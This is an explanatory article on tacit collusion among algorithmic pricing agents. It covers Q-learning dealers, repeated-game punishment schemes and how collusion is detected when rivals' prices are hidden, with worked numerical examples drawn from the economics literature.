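# Tacit collusion and algorithmic cooperation: identifying punishment when competitors' actions are hidden

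## Competitive prices, repeated markets and learning agents

Firms that sell similar products would usually earn more if they all kept prices high, but each could often earn even more by charging slightly less than the others. In tacit collusion, firms keep prices high without an agreement because each expects to be punished if it undercuts the others. Sellers now leave much of their pricing to software, some of which learns by trial and error. Researchers have asked whether such programs can arrive at high prices on their own and, if so, what keeps prices high. The second question is much harder to answer when the programs cannot see what their competitors are doing.

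In financial markets, a dealer, or market maker, trades a security with anyone who asks and earns the spread, the gap between the price it quotes and what the security is worth. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) had two learning programs quote prices to a million clients, one after another. After each client, a program observed only its own profit on that client, not the other program's quote. It also kept no record of past trades that it could react to. Across 1,000 runs, the quotes settled, on average, well above the competitive price.

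Colliard and colleagues do not think this is collusion, because they designed the experiment to rule out tacit collusion. Han (2021), in *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*, studied a similar market and used the word "cooperation" because most of his programs lack the memory needed to punish anyone. Which word fits depends on what a competitive price is and on what such programs can learn and remember.

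### One period, two dealers

In the simplest version of Han's market, one investor arrives each period to trade one unit. Two dealers each quote a spread of either 0.41 or 0.8, and neither sees the other's choice first. The investor trades with whoever quotes less; if the quotes are equal, the dealers split the order. The spread is the dealer's profit on a full unit. In each cell below, dealer A's profit comes first.

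| | B quotes 0.41 | B quotes 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **A quotes 0.41** | 0.205, 0.205 | 0.41, 0 |
| **A quotes 0.8** | 0, 0.41 | 0.4, 0.4 |

A best response is the choice that earns a player the most, given what the others do. If B quotes 0.41, A earns 0.205 by matching and nothing by quoting 0.8. If B quotes 0.8, A earns 0.41 by undercutting and 0.4 by matching. Either way A's best response is 0.41, and the same holds for B.

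In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only equilibrium here is for both dealers to quote 0.41. If both quote 0.8, either dealer can gain 0.01 by quoting 0.41 instead. If one quotes 0.8 and the other 0.41, the dealer quoting 0.8 earns nothing and could earn 0.205 by also quoting 0.41.

The joint-profit maximum is the set of choices with the largest total profit. Here it is the pair of high quotes, which earns the two dealers 0.8 together, while every other pair earns them 0.41. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. A dealer gains only 0.01 by quoting low when the other quotes high, and if both quote low, each earns 0.195 less than if both had quoted high. In a single period, though, each dealer still earns more by quoting low, whatever the other does. Threats would not help either. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive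 Up Prices* explains that they do not work in a single-round game because the players have no later round in which to carry them out.

This reasoning can fail when one number changes, as in Han's example where dealers choose between 0.1 and 0.8. A dealer that undercuts alone then earns 0.1 instead of 0.4, so neither dealer wants to undercut, and both quoting high is a Nash equilibrium, as is both quoting low. Two dealers who quote 0.8 in that market may be playing best responses without any threat of punishment. An observer can therefore infer little from a high spread without a stated competitive benchmark, the outcome that serves as the zero point for measuring collusion.

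### How far above competition

When firms can charge any price, the best response can be written as a formula. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) uses a market with linear demand, in which a firm's best response to an average competitor price of $\bar p$ is to charge $(a + c\bar p)/(2b)$. The constant $a$ sets the size of demand, $b$ measures how fast a firm loses sales as its own price rises, and $c$ measures how fast it gains sales as its competitors' prices rise. If all firms charge the same price and each is responding optimally to the others, that price is $a/(2b-c)$, the Nash price. The paper calls any price above it supra-competitive.

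A competitive price in this sense can be above cost. When products are identical and customers always buy the cheaper one, firms undercut each other until price equals marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. When products differ somewhat, a firm that charges more keeps some of its customers, so the Nash price stays above marginal cost.

Most experiments on pricing programs use a market of the second sort, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, made standard. Two firms each pay 1 to supply a unit and set prices $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the same moment. Firm 1 then sells

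$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1},$$

where the final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. The Nash price is about 1.473 and the monopoly price, which maximises joint profit, about 1.925. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the corresponding profits at 0.223 and 0.337 per firm. The temptation to undercut is larger than in the dealer example: against a rival at 1.925, a firm does best at about 1.66, where it earns roughly 0.41.

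The collusion index places an observed average price $\bar p$ on the scale between the two benchmarks:

$$\text{collusion index} = \frac{\bar p - p^{N}}{p^{M} - p^{N}} = \frac{\bar p - 1.473}{1.925 - 1.473}.$$

The index is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in this market and found an average index of 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775.

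Calvano and colleagues instead built their measure from profits, and it is easy to confuse with the price index. If both firms charge 1.775, the price index is 0.67 but the profit index is about 0.87, because a firm's profit changes little with the common price when that price is close to the monopoly level. The profit gains of 70 to 90 percent that Calvano and colleagues report and the price index of 0.668 that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report therefore describe rather similar behaviour.

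Small profit gains also need careful interpretation, because the programs choose from a menu of 15 prices that does not include the exact Nash price. Calvano and colleagues calculate that firms that simply rounded up to the next price on the menu would show a profit gain of about 12 percent. Average quotes can also mislead in a dealer market. If one dealer quotes 0.41 and the other 0.8, the average quote is halfway up the scale, but the investor pays 0.41.

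Researchers still use the same market and the same two benchmarks to study newer kinds of program. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, had language models set the prices. The share of runs that ended above 1.473 was 76 percent under one wording of the models' instructions and 29 percent under another.

### Repetition and the discount factor

Sellers rarely compete only once. In a repeated game, they play the same one-period game many times, and a strategy is a rule that can make the next quote depend on what has happened so far. To compare streams of profit, economists multiply a profit that arrives $t$ periods from now by $\delta^t$, where the discount factor $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. Calvano and colleagues set $\delta$ at 0.95. Earning 0.4 in every period for ever is then worth $0.4/(1-0.95) = 8$ today, and earning 0.205 is worth 4.1.

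The 0.01 that a dealer gains by undercutting once is trivial compared with those sums. But undercutting leads to later losses only if the other dealer changes its quotes in response, and repetition makes such a response possible without guaranteeing it. If both dealers quote 0.41 in every period regardless of what happened before, neither can do better by deviating, so the one-period equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. With $\delta = 0$, dealers give no weight to later losses, so no response could deter undercutting.

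A known last period also matters, because rational players can reason backward from it. Colliard and colleagues' dealers face a fixed number of clients. A rational dealer quotes the last client the competitive price because there are no future profits to protect. Since that quote is settled in advance, the dealer also has nothing to protect with the client before, and so on back to the first. Rational dealers who understood the game would therefore charge the competitive price a million times in a row. The learning programs lacked this understanding and had no information about how many competitors they had, or whether they had any.

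### How a Q-learning agent sets its price

Nearly all of these programs use Q-learning, a method that the computer scientist Chris Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker in a stable environment. The program, or agent, keeps a table of Q-values, each of which estimates what a particular action is worth in a particular situation, or state. Colliard and colleagues describe each round as three steps. The agent picks a quote, usually the one with the highest value in its table. It then receives a profit from the market. Finally, it revises only the value of the quote it used.

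The revision is a weighted average of old and new:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\left[\text{profit} + \delta \times \text{best value in the next state}\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much weight the latest experience gets. Calvano and colleagues mostly use 0.15. The last term accounts for future rewards, so an action gets some credit for leading to a good state.

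Suppose a dealer in the 0.41/0.8 market has settled on 0.8 against a rival who also quotes 0.8, and take $\delta = 0$ for simplicity. The dealer's value for 0.8 is 0.4. Its value for 0.41 is 0.205, left over from a time when both dealers quoted low. If it tries 0.41 once, it earns 0.41 and updates that value to $0.85 \times 0.205 + 0.15 \times 0.41$, or about 0.236. This is still far below 0.4, so the dealer returns to 0.8, although undercutting was the better choice. If the rival stayed at 0.8 throughout, the dealer would need 19 trials of 0.41 before its value for 0.41 exceeded its value for 0.8.

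An agent that always chose the action with the highest value in its table would never learn about the alternatives, so its designers make it explore. In the most common scheme, it picks an action at random with probability $e^{-\beta t}$ in period $t$ and otherwise chooses the one with the highest value. With $\beta = 4\times10^{-6}$, the setting Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, the agent still picks at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, but less than 2 percent of the time after a million.

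Han's agents explore differently. They choose each quote with a probability that rises with its value, and a "temperature" sets how sharply it rises. The learning rate shrinks over time, but the temperature stays fixed. At his lower temperature of 0.01, a dealer that valued a quote of 0.41 at 0.41 and a quote of 0.8 at 0.4 would still quote 0.8 about a quarter of the time, however long the market ran.

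A single Q-learning agent in a stable environment will, under fairly mild conditions, eventually find the best policy. When two agents learn at the same time, each one's environment changes as the other learns, and no general theorem guarantees that they will settle down, let alone reach a Nash equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues therefore check whether each run has settled, counting it as finished when neither agent's preferred price in any state has changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all their runs met this criterion. Prices also depend on the algorithm. When Deng and colleagues used methods that replace the table with a neural network, prices generally ended closer to the Nash price than under tabular Q-learning.

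### Agents with and without memory

An agent's possible reactions depend on how its designers define a state. Calvano and colleagues give their agents a memory of one period, so the state is the pair of prices the two firms charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices for each firm, there are 225 states, and the table has 3,375 cells, one for each combination of state and price. Such an agent can learn to charge 1.9 after one pair of prices and 1.5 after another. It needs at least this ability to respond to a price cut.

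A memoryless agent has a single state, so its table is one column with one value per quote. Once learning stops, it makes the same choice whatever its rival did the day before. Taking future rewards into account doesn't help it, because in the long run the future term in the update adds the same amount to every quote's value and doesn't change their ranking.

While learning is still on, even a memoryless agent can appear to retaliate. If the rival repeatedly undercuts the dealer who has settled on 0.8 with a value of 0.4, the dealer earns nothing each period, and the value it assigns to that quote falls by 15 percent each time. After five rounds the value drops below 0.205, and the dealer switches to the low quote. The dealer has only revised an average, though an outsider could easily mistake the switch for punishment. Experimenters can tell punishment from learning by freezing the policy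 (switching off learning and exploration) before they watch how an agent responds.

Pricing programs without memory do not always price competitively. When Calvano and colleagues removed their programs' memory, the programs priced almost competitively, but Colliard and colleagues' dealer programs had no memory and still charged more than the competitive price.

Having memory is also different from seeing competitors' quotes. Han gives some of his dealers memory by making the state both dealers' last quotes, so those dealers also gain the ability to see each other's quotes. A dealer could instead remember only its own quotes and profits. In the 0.41/0.8 market, it could still infer its rival's quote, because if it quoted 0.8 and earned nothing, the other dealer must have quoted 0.41. In Colliard and colleagues' market, zero profit might mean only that the client found both prices too high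 and didn't trade.

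## Tacit collusion defined by punishment for deviation

A program that remembers a rival's price cut can respond to it, and most economists think high prices are collusive only if firms keep them high because they expect such a response. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, turned this idea into a definition meant to cover pricing software. Firms collude when they use strategies that reward a firm for keeping to a supra-competitive outcome and punish it for departing from it. Under this definition, collusion refers to the strategies and not to the high prices they produce, which can also arise without collusion.

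Researchers still use punishment to distinguish collusive results from merely supra-competitive ones. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) studies programs that split up large trades to limit their effect on the price, and it treats evidence of punishment in the programs' learned strategies as grounds for calling a result collusive.

### Why Harrington includes the mechanism

In the published version of the paper, Harrington (2019) gives the example of firms that lobby a government for a minimum price above the competitive level. The regulation then keeps customers paying supra-competitive prices without any arrangement among the firms.

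His other reason starts from the fact that a firm loses money if it raises its price while its rivals stay at the competitive price. It needs the rivals to charge more too, and it can bring that about only if their future profits depend on what they charge now. Harrington therefore defines collusion by a causal link between one firm's price today and the other firms' prices tomorrow. In the 2018 draft he adds that a cause requires neither intent nor understanding. Two programs could collude in this sense without anyone at either firm knowing.

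The price-floor example shows that high prices and collusion are not the same. The second argument assumes more, namely that sellers would undercut if they had nothing to lose later. The learning dealer stays at 0.8 because its table undervalues the lower quote, not because of any later loss. Harrington's definition excludes this dealer, although its customers pay the same spread as they would under a cartel.

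Harrington compares collusion to a contract that no court will enforce. The firms have to enforce it themselves, so the penalty must be large enough to deter each firm from deviating, and the others must want to impose it if one does.

### When punishment deters

Let $\pi^c$ be a firm's profit per period while everyone keeps to the high price, $\pi^d$ its profit in the period when it undercuts, and $\pi^n$ its profit when everyone competes. Suppose that a cut leads all firms to price competitively for the next $T$ periods and then to return to the high price. A firm has no reason to undercut if

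$$\pi^d - \pi^c \;\le\; (\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^T)\,(\pi^c - \pi^n).$$

The left side is the one-off gain from undercutting and the right side is the discounted loss from the punishment. If the punishment lasts for ever, the sum in brackets becomes $\delta/(1-\delta)$, and the condition simplifies to

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^d - \pi^c}{\pi^d - \pi^n}.$$

In Han's two-dealer market with quotes of 0.41 and 0.8, each dealer earns 0.4 when both quote high and 0.205 when both quote low, while a dealer that undercuts a high quote earns 0.41. Permanent reversion to low quotes deters undercutting once the discount factor reaches 0.01/0.205, or about 0.049. At a discount factor of 0.95, a dealer that undercuts gains 0.01 and gives up future profits worth about 3.7. Even one period of low quotes is enough to deter undercutting at any discount factor above roughly 0.051.

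In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) analyze two firms that sell the same product at the same cost. A firm that slightly undercuts the collusive price takes the whole market and doubles its profit, but earns nothing once competition resumes, so collusion requires a discount factor of at least 1/2. With $n$ firms the threshold is $1 - 1/n$, or 2/3 for three firms, because each additional firm leaves everyone with a smaller share to protect and more customers to steal. In the differentiated market that Calvano and colleagues made standard, the threat of permanent reversion to the Nash price can sustain the monopoly price if the discount factor is at least about 0.4.

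Retaliation can hurt a rival without meeting this condition. In Harrington's numerical example, two firms earn 4 each at high prices and 2 each at low prices, and a firm that undercuts alone earns 6. One of the pricing rules he describes responds to a price cut with one period of low prices and then returns to high prices. Under this rule, a firm that undercuts gains 2 immediately and loses only $2\delta$ in the next period, so undercutting is profitable at every discount factor below 1, although Harrington writes that the rule will persist if the programs give enough weight to future profits.

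The same problem affects an early experiment by Calvano and colleagues that Harrington uses to show that programs can learn to collude. The programs settled on the one-period punishment rule in 43 percent of periods. With the profits and discount factor Harrington lists, undercutting a competitor that follows this rule raises profit by 0.5 now and lowers it by 0.475 later, so the retaliation the programs had learned was slightly too weak to make undercutting unprofitable.

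Some researchers now measure both the immediate gain from a price cut and the later losses. Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, trained pairs of neural-network programs in the standard market. They settled at an average price of 1.646, about 12 percent above the Nash price. When Banerjee forced one program to make a deep cut from a high price, its immediate gain did not cover its later losses. Banerjee then trained new pairs in a market where some buyers commit for a while to any seller that cuts deeply enough, which shields that seller from part of the retaliation. The same cut became profitable, and the average price fell to about 6 percent above Nash. This is good evidence that the later losses had been helping to keep prices up.

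### Trigger strategies and penal codes

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, worked out the simplest scheme of this kind. Everyone keeps to the desired path until someone deviates, after which everyone plays the one-period Nash equilibrium forever. Economists call this a trigger strategy, or "grim trigger" because the punishment never ends. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state that if players are patient enough, such strategies can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the one-period equilibrium does.

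In the paper's introduction, Friedman argues that the usual notion of a threat makes no sense in a repeated game without binding agreements, and he proposes "temptation" as the nearest counterpart. Each player only has to expect that the others will go back to competing if it deviates, and no one needs to announce this.

That expectation is reasonable because, once both dealers have gone back to 0.41, neither gains by quoting anything else. Tit-for-tat, another rule that Harrington describes, fails this test. It copies whatever the other firm did in the previous period. Suppose that both dealers use it and dealer A undercuts once. In the next period B copies the low quote while A, copying B, returns to 0.8. They then swap quotes every period, so each dealer alternates between earning 0.41 and earning nothing. At a discount factor of 0.95, this is worth about 4.2 to B when it starts to retaliate.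 If B ignored the cut instead, both dealers would quote 0.8 from then on and B's profits would be worth 8. Tit-for-tat would deter A if A expected B to follow it, but B would be better off not retaliating.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such empty threats because it requires each player's strategy to be a best response at every point in the game, including points that players reach only after someone deviates. Fudenberg and Maskin explain that when a punishment also hurts the punishers, they must face punishment themselves if they fail to carry it out, and so must anyone who fails to punish them. This seems to require an endless series of increasingly complicated threats.

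*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) shows that players can do without most of this complexity. A simple penal code sets one punishment path for each player and uses it after any deviation by that player, however large or small. With two dealers, the code has three paths: the one they are meant to follow and one punishment for each of them. If a player deviates from any punishment path, that player's own punishment starts from the beginning. Abreu proved that a simple penal code can sustain any outcome that players can sustain in a subgame-perfect equilibrium with pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomising.

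A punishment that loses money for every dealer can still be credible if it restarts whenever a dealer avoids it. Suppose that Han's dealers could also quote a spread of −0.1 and trade at a loss. After any deviation, both must quote −0.1 for one period, losing 0.05 each, and then return to 0.8. A dealer could avoid the loss by quoting higher and letting the other take the whole order, but it would then face the same punishment in the next period. With a discount factor of 0.95, accepting the loss is worth $-0.05 + 0.95 \times 8 = 7.55$, and avoiding it is worth $0.95 \times 7.55$, or about 7.17. Both dealers therefore prefer to accept the loss. Given this punishment, undercutting from 0.8 gains a dealer 0.01 and costs it about 0.43.

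Economists call behaviour on-path if it occurs while everyone follows the scheme, and off-path if it occurs only after someone has deviated. The punishment in all these schemes is off-path, so if the threat of it deters deviation, the dealers keep quoting 0.8 and nobody sees the punishment.

### Responses that resemble punishment

A firm that follows a rival's price cut may not be punishing the rival. Suppose both firms in the standard market charge 1.775, roughly the average price that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found, and firm 2 cuts to 1.70. Firm 1 could match the cut, but if it cared only about its current profit, it would charge about 1.57, its best response to 1.70. To hurt firm 2 more than that, firm 1 would have to price below 1.57 and give up some of its own current profit.

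If firm 1 charges 1.57, it is behaving as an ordinary competitor would. Its lower price takes some sales from firm 2, but firm 1 would have chosen that price even if the two were never to compete again. An observer who sees only that firm 1 cut its price after firm 2 did cannot tell this reaction from a learned punishment.

A firm's own market power can also be mistaken for tacit collusion. The Nash price in this market is already well above cost, and each firm would charge it even without fearing its rival's future reaction. Ivaldi and colleagues distinguish tacit collusion from high prices that come from firms' individual responses to market conditions, and Harrington likewise counts such prices as competitive.

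*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) tries to screen out these cases with three criteria. First, departing from the learned behaviour must be profitable in the short term. Second, the behaviour must break down if the agents are short-sighted. Third, when one generating company starts to maximise its short-term profit, the others must lower their mark-ups in a way that reduces that company's profit. The first criterion excludes markets like Han's example with quotes of 0.1 and 0.8, where the high quote is already a best response. The third is weaker on its own, since a best response to a more aggressive rival can also lower the rival's profit.

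### Costly and costless punishment

Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, proposes a way to tell the two apart. Punishment is costly if the punishing firm cuts its price below the level that would maximize its short-term profit, given what the others charge, and costless if it cuts only to that level. The loss-making quote of −0.1 is costly punishment, and so is a price below 1.57 in the example above.

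Dorner argues that only costly punishment is strong evidence that firms are trying to collude. Firms in competitive markets undercut each other all the time, so costless "punishment" turns up nearly everywhere, and its severity depends on market features that firms usually cannot control. But a firm that gives up profit to hurt a rival needs some longer-term reason. Dorner accepts that costless punishment can sometimes sustain high prices too, and suggests looking in that case for other signs, such as firms keeping prices up despite an obvious short-term gain from lowering them.

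The distinction does not work well in the two-dealer market, where the low quote is always the best response, so a dealer that retaliates with 0.41 gives up no current profit. Grim trigger there fully meets Harrington's definition and deters undercutting at almost any discount factor, but Dorner's test would detect no costly punishment.

Price matching is an even harder case. *Tacit collusion with price-matching punishments* (Lu and Wright, 2010) studies firms that, roughly speaking, match the lowest price any of them charged in the previous period, and gives conditions under which this rule supports collusive prices in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But a firm that matches a price of 1.70 when its best response is 1.57 treats the undercutter more gently than self-interest would suggest. Matching deters the cut because the lower price persists, so the undercutter gains customers for one period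 and then shares a less profitable market.

Lu and Wright also find that matching can never support the monopoly price. Near that price, a small cut by both firms barely changes their profits, so having a cut matched is hardly a penalty, while the firm that cuts first gains until its rival matches. In the standard market with a discount factor of 0.95, matching deters small cuts only at prices up to about 1.91, compared with a monopoly price of 1.925. That limit is still well above the average price at which most experimental programs settle.

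Banerjee's programs seem to behave similarly. When Banerjee lowered one program's price by about 0.157 and held it there for five periods, its rival had cut its own price by about 0.057 on average by the end. That took the rival's price from 1.646 to about 1.59, still above its best response of about 1.48. Banerjee calls this punishment, and the forced cuts in the same study were unprofitable. By Dorner's standard, though, the response is milder than ordinary competition.

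Costly punishment is therefore useful evidence of a scheme, but a scheme can work without it. Dorner's fallback is to look for restraint, which would pick up both the price matchers and Banerjee's programs. It would also pick up a dealer that stays at 0.8 only because it has never learned how profitable 0.41 is. To separate these cases, a researcher has to find out what would happen after a deviation and whether the deviation would be profitable.

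### Explicit, tacit and looser meanings

Harrington's definition doesn't cover how firms come to use their strategies. Collusion is explicit if firms talk about it and tacit if they reach it without talking. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, refine this distinction by separating how firms start colluding from how they keep colluding. In their reading of the literature, economists call collusion tacit only when firms neither communicate nor pay each other at either stage. If firms communicate at the start but not afterward, economists call the collusion explicit, while lawyers would probably call it a tacit agreement.

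The theory of trigger strategies and penal codes covers only the second stage. Green and colleagues point out that it shows firms could sustain high prices without talking once they had settled on the right strategies, but does not explain how they would settle on them. They doubt that firms could often do so without talking, because the strategies can be complicated and there are many to choose from. Learning programs are interesting partly because they might arrive at such strategies by trial and error, whereas human cartels do so by talking.

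Some economists define tacit collusion more loosely, without mentioning punishment. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2007) describe it as the ability of a group of firms to coordinate, even without explicit agreement, to raise prices or profits at consumers' expense. In their 2003 report, they write that economists call this collusion because of its outcome, since prices may resemble those of an explicit cartel, and that "tacit coordination" might be a better legal term.

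Ivaldi and colleagues, however, rely on retaliation as much as Harrington does when they explain how tacit collusion works. Retaliation must impose a loss large enough to prevent deviations, and firms must find it worthwhile to carry out. For human managers, the two definitions will usually identify the same markets, since a manager who could gain by undercutting needs some reason not to. They can differ for software. Colliard and colleagues' dealer programs ended up with high spreads without any agreement. This fits the looser wording if "coordinate" means only arriving at high prices together, but it does not fit the explanation by retaliation, because the programs had no memory.

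## How punishment works when rivals' actions cannot be seen

A threat to punish undercutting works only if somebody notices it. Many sellers see only their own sales, or a market price that other things also affect, and have to guess what their rivals did. Economists call this imperfect monitoring. It is public if all firms see the same noisy signal and private if each firm sees its own.

### Secret price cuts

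Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treats collusion as a problem of policing. A firm that can secretly break a price agreement earns more than one that keeps to it, so the others need a way to detect cheating. Stigler thought that once they detect a discount, they will match it, and it will no longer be worth offering.

Discounts are harder to hide when a seller gives them to many customers. If each customer who gets a discount has a 1 percent chance of revealing it to a rival, a seller who gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63 percent chance of exposure, and with 1,000 customers exposure is almost certain. But a seller can win a large buyer with a single discount, so Stigler expected collusion to hold up better against small buyers than against large ones.

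With large buyers, rivals have to infer price cuts from the movement of customers. In Stigler's model, all sellers are the same size, as are all buyers, and each buyer returns to its usual seller with a fixed probability. Every seller loses some customers by chance, so it suspects a rival only if it loses unusually many and that rival gains unusually many of them. Stigler defined "unusually many" in both cases as more than one standard deviation above the average. With ten sellers, 100 buyers and a 90 percent chance that a buyer returns, a price cutter could raise its sales by 5.4 percent by taking customers from any one rival without arousing suspicion, or by about 50 percent by taking them from all nine. If the nine pooled their records, it could gain only 28.9 percent without arousing suspicion.

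Waiting also helps firms detect cheating. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50. Losing 20 could easily be bad luck, but losing 400 out of 1,000 almost certainly means the die is unfair. Stigler considered this evidence useful only where buyers purchase often, since otherwise it takes too long to collect.

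He estimated that an honest rival would cross both of his suspicion lines by chance about one time in ten. If suspicion leads to retaliation, sellers who never cheat will sometimes retaliate against each other, a problem he did not explore.

### Price wars without cheating

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that sell an identical product and choose how much to produce. The market price is $p_t = \theta_t\,p(Q_t)$, where $Q_t$ is total output and $\theta_t$ is a random demand shock that averages 1. Each firm sees the price and knows its own output, but sees neither the shock nor anyone else's output. A low price could come from weak demand or from a rival that produced too much, so firms may punish when no one has overproduced.

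The firms settle on a restricted level of output, a trigger price and a length for price wars. In normal times each produces at the restricted level. If the market price falls below the trigger, they all switch to their Cournot outputs, the Nash equilibrium when firms choose quantities. They stay there for a fixed number of periods, regardless of the price, and then return to the restricted level.

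A firm that overproduces in normal times earns more at once and makes a war more likely. Let $a$ be the chance that a normal period ends in a war when everyone complies, and $a'$ the chance when one firm overproduces. As before, $\pi^c$, $\pi^d$ and $\pi^n$ are a firm's profits from complying, deviating and competing. For a war of $T$ periods, write $S = \delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^T$. Overproducing does not pay if

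$$\pi^d - \pi^c \;\le\; (a' - a)\,\frac{S\,(\pi^c - \pi^n)}{1 + aS}.$$

With perfect monitoring, $a = 0$ and $a' = 1$, which gives the ordinary condition for a punishment of $T$ periods. Noise makes the right side smaller because cheating raises the chance of a war only from $a$ to $a'$, and because the firm has less to lose when future false alarms would have reduced its profits anyway.

Green and Porter give an example in which a normal week has a 2.5 percent chance of setting off a ten-week price war. The firms then have about one war a year and spend a fifth of their time fighting. If discounting over a few weeks is negligible, the start of a war costs a firm about eight weeks' worth of the difference between collusive and competitive profit. If overproducing doubles the weekly chance of war to 5 percent, the expected penalty is 0.025 × 8, or a fifth of one week's difference in profit.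 If the firms could see each other's output, the same ten-week war would deter overproducing even if the temptation were fifty times as large.

Firms can make up for weak deterrence by colluding less ambitiously, which leaves less to gain from cheating. Green and Porter cite a result that, in the most profitable scheme of this kind, firms produce an output other than the monopoly output in normal times. They give up some profit during those periods so that price wars can be rarer or shorter.

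No firm in the model ever cheats. Each can work out that its rivals have no reason to overproduce, so all of them know that a low price came from weak demand. They still respond to it by switching to Cournot output. Once the others have switched, a firm can only lose by producing a different amount, and if firms ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and they would stop restraining their output. Punishment therefore occurs on the equilibrium path.

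The model requires a stable industry in which firms control only their output, so they cannot single out one rival for punishment. Firms must also have the same information, except about their own production, because they all have to agree on whether a price war is under way. Green and Porter thought firms would probably need an explicit agreement to set up such an intricate scheme, though a tacit one was logically possible. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues later put Q-learning programs into a market of this type in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021).

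### Five missed orders

Dealers may not even have a market price to go by. *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market* (Ganesh, Vadori and colleagues, 2019) simulates a market in which dealers see a reference price from an exchange, their own trades and their market share, but not each other's quotes.

Suppose that in the two-dealer market with quotes of 0.41 and 0.8, a coin toss gives the whole order to one dealer when the quotes are equal, instead of splitting it. Average profits stay at 0.4 each when both dealers quote 0.8 and 0.205 each when both quote 0.41. But a dealer sees only whether it got the order, and must infer its rival's quote from that alone.

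A dealer that quotes 0.8 and wins the order knows that its rival did not undercut. If it loses the order, the rival may have undercut or may have matched the quote and won the tie-breaking toss. A single undercut often doesn't change who wins, because the undercutter would have won the toss half the time anyway.

Suppose the dealers treat five misses in a row as evidence of cheating. If both quote 0.8, each dealer has a 1 in 32 chance of missing any five consecutive orders. The first such run ends after 62 periods on average for a given dealer, and after 31 if a run by either dealer counts. The table shows what happens if every such run leads to ten periods at 0.41.

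| Misses in a row that start a war | Average wait for a false alarm, either dealer | Share of time at war | Average profit per dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 periods | 59% | 0.285 |
| 5 | 31 periods | 24% | 0.352 |
| 10 | 1,023 periods | 1% | 0.398 |

With a limit of ten, the dealers keep nearly all of the collusive profit, but a dealer that undercuts every time can take ten orders in a row before its rival reacts. With a limit of three, the rival reacts sooner, but the dealers spend more than half their time in price wars that started without any undercutting.

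Occasional cheating is much harder to spot. If B undercuts in one period out of ten, chosen at random, A's chance of missing an order rises from 50 to 55 percent, and A's average wait for five straight misses falls from 62 periods to about 42. Because such runs also happen when B is honest, a single run is still weak evidence of cheating. Counting all misses works better than looking for runs, but it is slow. After 100 orders, A expects five extra misses, which is one standard deviation of chance variation. After 400 orders, A expects 20 extra misses, which is two standard deviations.

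A worse problem with the five-miss rule is that the threat of war can encourage undercutting. Suppose A has missed four orders in a row. Quoting 0.8 again gives it an even chance of a fifth miss, which would trigger a war, while quoting 0.41 guarantees it the order and ends the run of misses. At this point, the threat deters B from undercutting but gives A an extra reason to do so.

Changing the limit does not help. Undercutting makes a dealer more likely to win the order, so if a win by B makes a price war more likely, a win by A must make it less likely. A war that hurts both dealers equally can therefore deter only one of them at a time. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) found the same problem in a market with hidden prices and visible but random market shares, which is close to Stigler's original setting. In that market, price wars after lopsided sales do not raise profits above the competitive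 level, but schemes that treat the firms differently can.

Dealers who can decline to quote can take turns, which is a simple scheme of that second type. One quotes 0.8 while the other stays out, and they swap roles after each order. A dealer that misses an order on its own turn knows for certain that the other cheated. At a discount factor of 0.95, a dealer that waits for its next turn has future profits worth about 7.8, while one that takes the order at 0.41 and faces low quotes forever after gets about 4.3. Green and Porter make a similar point about firms that rotate winning bids. Each firm clearly sees when another bids out of turn, so price wars never need to happen.

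### When quick reactions make collusion impossible

In Green and Porter's market, extra output by any firm lowers the price, so the threat of a price war deters all of them from overproducing. But the firms cannot tell from the price which of them overproduced. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) prove in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* that under some conditions this makes collusion impossible.

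In one model, two firms make identical goods and choose how much to produce. The public price depends on total supply plus noise, and news about the price accumulates smoothly, without sudden jumps. As the time between output adjustments shrinks toward zero, the highest profit the firms can sustain falls to the one-period Nash level.

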